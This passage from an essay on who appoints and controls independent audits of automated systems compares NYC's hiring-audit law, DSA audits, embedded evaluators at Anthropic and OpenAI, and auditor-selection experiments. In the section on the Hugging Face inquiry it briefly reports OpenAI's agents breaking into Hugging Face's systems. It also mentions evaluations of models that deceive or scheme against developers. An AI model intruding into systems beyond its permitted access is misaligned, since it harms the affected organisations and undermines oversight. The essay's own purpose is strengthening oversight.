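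Some hosts add random noise to the totals instead. If each of the vendor's two counts, 400 of 8,000 and 130 of 2,000, may be off by up to 20, the reported gap could be anywhere between 0.25 and 2.75 points, which is too imprecise to test a 2-point limit. It is better to let the auditor see the exact figures inside the environment and certify whether they meet the limit, while only rounded figures leave it. The auditor also has to confirm that the environment contains the right model and data, for instance by checking hashes.

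Pseudonymised data are real records in which codes replace names. The auditor can recalculate every rate but can't look up a case file or interview a claimant without the agency's help, and the agency then learns whom the auditor has chosen. To prevent this, an independent person could hold the list that links codes to names. EU law still treats these records as personal data because someone can identify the people in them, so the agency needs a legal basis for sharing them. Synthetic data avoid much of this difficulty, but Zaccour and colleagues found that they tend to hide the disparities the auditor is looking for. They are useful mainly for writing and debugging the test code before running it on the real records.

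The most restrictive compromise is a neutral expert, accepted by both sides, who sees everything but reports only conclusions, such as "the gap in these data is below 2 points". This confines the vendor's secrets to one person, but the auditor has to take the expert's work on trust and can't follow up an odd result. The expert's findings also depend on the question asked. An expert asked only whether FST's formula was sound might have answered yes without finding the function that discarded data. The expert's instructions should therefore require a list of the tests performed and a warning about any serious problem outside the question.

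## Who appoints the auditor and who controls the report

A contract that lets an auditor into the agency's files usually comes with other terms. It may limit the audit to two questions, or let the agency approve the report before anyone else reads it. People tend to call an auditor independent if the auditor belongs to a separate organisation, but almost every outside auditor meets that test. It is more useful to split independence into five powers and ask who holds each:

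- selecting the auditor
- paying the auditor
- setting the scope, meaning the questions the audit has to answer
- deciding what the auditor sees
- editing the report or delaying its publication

If the invented benefits agency simply hires a consultancy, it holds all five, though it shares control over access with the vendor. The consultancy may still do honest work, but the agency can influence the result in ways no reader of the report would notice. It could ask four firms for a first impression and hire the one with the most favorable answer. If each firm has a 20% chance of accepting a weak claim, there is a 59% chance that at least one will. The agency could also limit the scope to country of birth, so the auditor never looks at disabled claimants, or withhold the finished report until after the launch.

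A company can have more or less control over what outside evaluators publish. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey of AI companies listed several possible arrangements. In the least restrictive, evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model is released. In an intermediate arrangement, they publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the findings. In the most restrictive, the company publishes the report itself after a review, and readers may not be able to tell whose conclusions they are reading.

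### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known test of a compulsory audit that the audited company pays for. Employers that use an automated tool to help decide on hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and they must post the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. Employers that don't comply face civil penalties.

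Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as several other factors therefore needs no audit. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group and divides each rate by the highest one. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can post that figure and keep using the tool. The auditor may also leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 90 claimants in an earlier example, out of the agency's 40,000 claims, would be far below that threshold.

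The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and supplies the data. Only the scope of the audit is mostly set by law.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 employers may have complied with the law without posting a report, because they may use no automated hiring tool, or may use one but give its score too little weight for the law to apply. Each employer makes that judgement itself and does not have to publish it.

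Suppose 5 of every 100 employers post a report. If 10 of the 100 use a tool that the law covers, 5 are in breach for not posting one. If 60 use such a tool, 55 are in breach. The employers' websites would look the same in both cases. An employer whose audit shows an embarrassing ratio, such as 0.5, could also avoid posting it by deciding that its recruiters don't rely on the score enough for the law to apply.

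In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's compliance reviews and complaint handling.

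Even the 17 breaches the Comptroller identified are only potential ones. The department had trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter (reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Applicants who don't know that a tool screened them have no reason to complain, so complaints don't reveal these violations either.

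The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement. The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation described it in a briefing for employers (WLF, 2026). More inspections will help, but the city would learn more from a missing report if every employer had to sign a public statement. The statement would say whether the employer uses an automated hiring tool and, if so, why the law does or doesn't cover it, and a false statement would itself be a breach.

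### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers, among other things, their duty to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, so it is probably the closest thing in EU law to a compulsory outside audit of a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

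The platform selects the audit firm. The firm can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit or the year after it. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the firm access to all relevant data and premises. The platform publishes the report and may remove confidential information, but regulators receive the full version and the reasons for each removal. This arrangement is much better than New York's, though the company keeps two main powers, choosing the auditor and paying it.

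Auditors must explain in their reports what they could not examine and why. In the first round of reports, which platforms published in late 2024, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. An accountancy firm would understandably not want to contradict the Commission, or its own client, while a case is open, but readers then get no conclusion on the duties most in doubt.

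The auditors also judge compliance with some vague duties, such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against a risk. The Commission's rules for the audits require reasonable assurance, the higher of the accountants' two levels, and require the platform to tell the auditor which benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. An auditor who simply adopts those benchmarks lets the platform set part of the audit's scope. The same could happen with a FRIA if the auditor accepted the agency's definition of "medium" harm without asking where it came from.

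### METR at Anthropic

In 2026, some frontier AI companies let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators mostly examine whether a model might deceive its developers or help cause a catastrophe, and rarely whether it discriminates. The arrangements are still instructive because the evaluators have published the terms in unusual detail.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, now had access similar to that of the company's own employees. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should examine the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).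 As Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out, Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require some redactions.

Redactions to audit reports can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models for the work.

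METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This right is valuable because, without such disclosure, readers can't tell whether missing evidence was redacted or never existed.

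The access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the report that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording may have been accurate, but it conveyed much less doubt. An auditor of the invented agency should likewise ask for earlier and internal drafts of the FRIA.

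METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that Anthropic does not use its power over redactions to suppress unwelcome conclusions.

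Deeper access may bring heavier redaction. For an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of an earlier risk report, METR saw five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, had no important redactions beyond those it noted. By autumn METR was seeing far more, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. This is only a guess, since the subject had also changed, but a company probably has more to hide from competitors when outsiders can see more.

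A month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

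The point about ties shows a gap in the five powers, which cover formal control but not friendships, so an auditor should disclose friendships separately. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, and METR's best protection is that people would notice if this happened after a critical report. A benefits agency that quietly dropped its auditor would attract much less attention.

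### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They will have access to a handful of models, but their access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

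Several of the terms favour Transluce. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. If the invented agency's auditor had the same rights, a refusal to hand over the discarded test runs would appear in the report, and the agency's leadership could not later say they hadn't been told about the disabled claimants.

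The other three have different terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR can set its own priorities within one large training run. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even so, a firm that may one day sell itself to its client has more at stake in the relationship than an audit fee.

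Under its interview terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings, but it would be awkward for an audit of a launch decision. If a caseworker at the invented agency told the auditor that colleagues confirm flags without opening the file, the auditor could check that in the software's logs. But if an engineer described a phone call in which a manager said the launch date was final, there might be no other evidence, and the agency could keep the content of the call out of the report by declining to confirm it.

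Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say OpenAI fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the four assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter a whistleblower. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

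### The Hugging Face inquiry and the White House accord

The outside inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems gave the company even more control. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation of the incident. The three researchers had six days, could answer only seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. No law gave anyone the right to investigate on better terms. California requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them so narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, that the break-in did not count.

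Seven questions may be enough if they are the right ones, but whoever agrees to them must do so before seeing the evidence. An investigator who finds on the fourth day that an eighth question matters more has no right to pursue it. The agency's auditor should therefore reserve some of the time, perhaps a fifth, for questions that come up during the work.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have committed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor who starts by the hiring deadline may at first have no standards to audit against.

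The table shows who holds the five powers in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Selects the auditor | Pays | Sets the scope | Decides what the auditor sees | Can edit or delay the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agency hires a consultancy | Agency | Agency | Agency | Agency and vendor | Agency |
| Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | City | Mostly employer or vendor | Employer posts a summary |
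| DSA, Article 37 | Platform, within limits | Platform | EU law | EU law, in principle | Platform can cut secrets from the public version only |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee; free use of models | By agreement | Anthropic | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, down to individual staff | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | By agreement | OpenAI | OpenAI can seek redactions; no results on internal models |
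| Hugging Face inquiry | Needed OpenAI's consent | Not stated by Goyal and colleagues | Seven agreed questions | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Not fixed by the deadlines | Not fixed by the deadlines | Not fixed by the deadlines |

Under the two compulsory schemes, the company does not set the audit's scope, but it chooses and pays the auditor. METR and Transluce take no fee, but the companies control their access. In every arrangement in the table, the audited organisation has at least some say in who audits it.

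### Could someone else appoint the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies for frontier AI, most of which would also suit a benefits agency. The mildest is accreditation, with several tiers, endorsements for particular specialities and a way of holding auditors to account. The agency could then identify which firms can calculate a wrongful-flag rate correctly. Accreditation would not transfer any of the five powers, and an accredited firm would still want next year's contract, though it would have more at stake than one client if it could lose its accreditation.

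Accreditation works better if somebody checks the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. For the fraud screen, it could rerun the stored test and compare the results with the auditor's. It would have more trouble noticing a question the agency had kept out of the audit's scope, unless it also reviewed the contracts.

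The more radical remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor and pay from a common pool, so that the audited organisation controls neither the auditor's selection nor their pay. The best evidence for this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor instead. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements.

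Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. A company-paid audit that puts the agency's gap at 1.9 points could understate the gap in the same way.

The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. It also tested audits of something that a second person could measure again. Random assignment would probably do less to improve audits of value judgements such as harm ratings, which can't be remeasured the way a wrongful-flag rate can.

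There are also practical objections to having a regulator assign auditors. The regulator may choose an auditor who knows little about machine learning, and vendors will be warier of sharing secrets with someone they didn't choose. Every deployer would have to pay into the pool, including small town councils with one simple system. And if the same ministry funds both the benefits agency and the regulator, the auditor may be less independent than it appears. As a reasonable compromise, the regulator could offer the agency three qualified auditors and let it reject one for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest.

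Until then, some weaker measures are available. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. An agency could adopt all of these measures in its next contract without waiting for a law.

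### Researchers whom nobody invited

Brundage and colleagues also propose safe harbours, which protect people who test a system in good faith from legal action if they follow established good practice. The audited organisation would not select or pay uninvited researchers, set their questions or see their reports in advance. It would control only their access, which is normally limited to what any member of the public can see.

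That is enough to test a chatbot, but a fraud screen has no public version. An outside researcher would have to test it by submitting invented benefit claims, which could itself be fraud. Immunity for this would be a lot to ask, and the false claims would take up caseworkers' time. A better solution would be a test page where approved researchers can submit invented claims and see whether the model flags them, without creating a real case. The agency would have to limit the number of queries so that nobody could copy the model or learn how to evade it.

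### A few insiders or many outsiders?

Goyal and colleagues place evaluators on a spectrum. At one end, embedded evaluators see a great deal, but few people can do the work, and each company has to agree to let them in. At the other end are uninvited researchers, journalists and academics, who are numerous and more independent but see much less.

The case for insiders is that some problems never reach the public version of a system. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have prevented the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo wants to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument also holds for the benefits agency, because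 outside tests would not show whether the managers could have waived the 2-point limit.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, a private verdict from one trusted team has little value, and companies should publish the evidence so that others can argue about it. This is a strong objection to relying on METR's redacted assessment, since METR itself found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The objection is weaker for a wrongful-flag rate, which any competent statistician can calculate, but it does apply to the agency's harm ratings, which is a good reason to publish the facts behind them.

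Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If the agency's auditor publishes the test code and the definitions, another team with the same data can repeat the work, even without access to the vendor's model.

Many outsiders may audit fairness better than one insider. Goyal and colleagues found that extra data improved an auditor's estimate of a fairness gap more than deeper access to the model did, and an agency can share suitable data more easily than a vendor can share its model. Outsiders also think of different groups to test. If each of 20 researchers independently has a 10% chance of thinking to check disabled claimants, the chance that at least one does so is 88%. The true figure would be lower, because researchers read the same papers and have similar ideas. Their findings would also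 be noisier, and with 20 researchers testing many groups, some would report gaps that were due to chance.

Placing auditors inside organizations takes too much work to do everywhere. In eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR spent about 27 person-weeks on essentially one question. A fraud screen would take less time, but there are far more town councils, banks and agencies than auditors.

The invented agency could combine the two by letting outsiders go first. A few months before launch, it would publish the totals for every group large enough to protect people's privacy, and open the test page to approved researchers. The auditor inside the agency would then check the gaps that outsiders reported against the individual records. The auditor would spend the remaining time on matters outsiders can't examine, such as why the papers for the launch meeting left out the 11% figure for disabled claimants.
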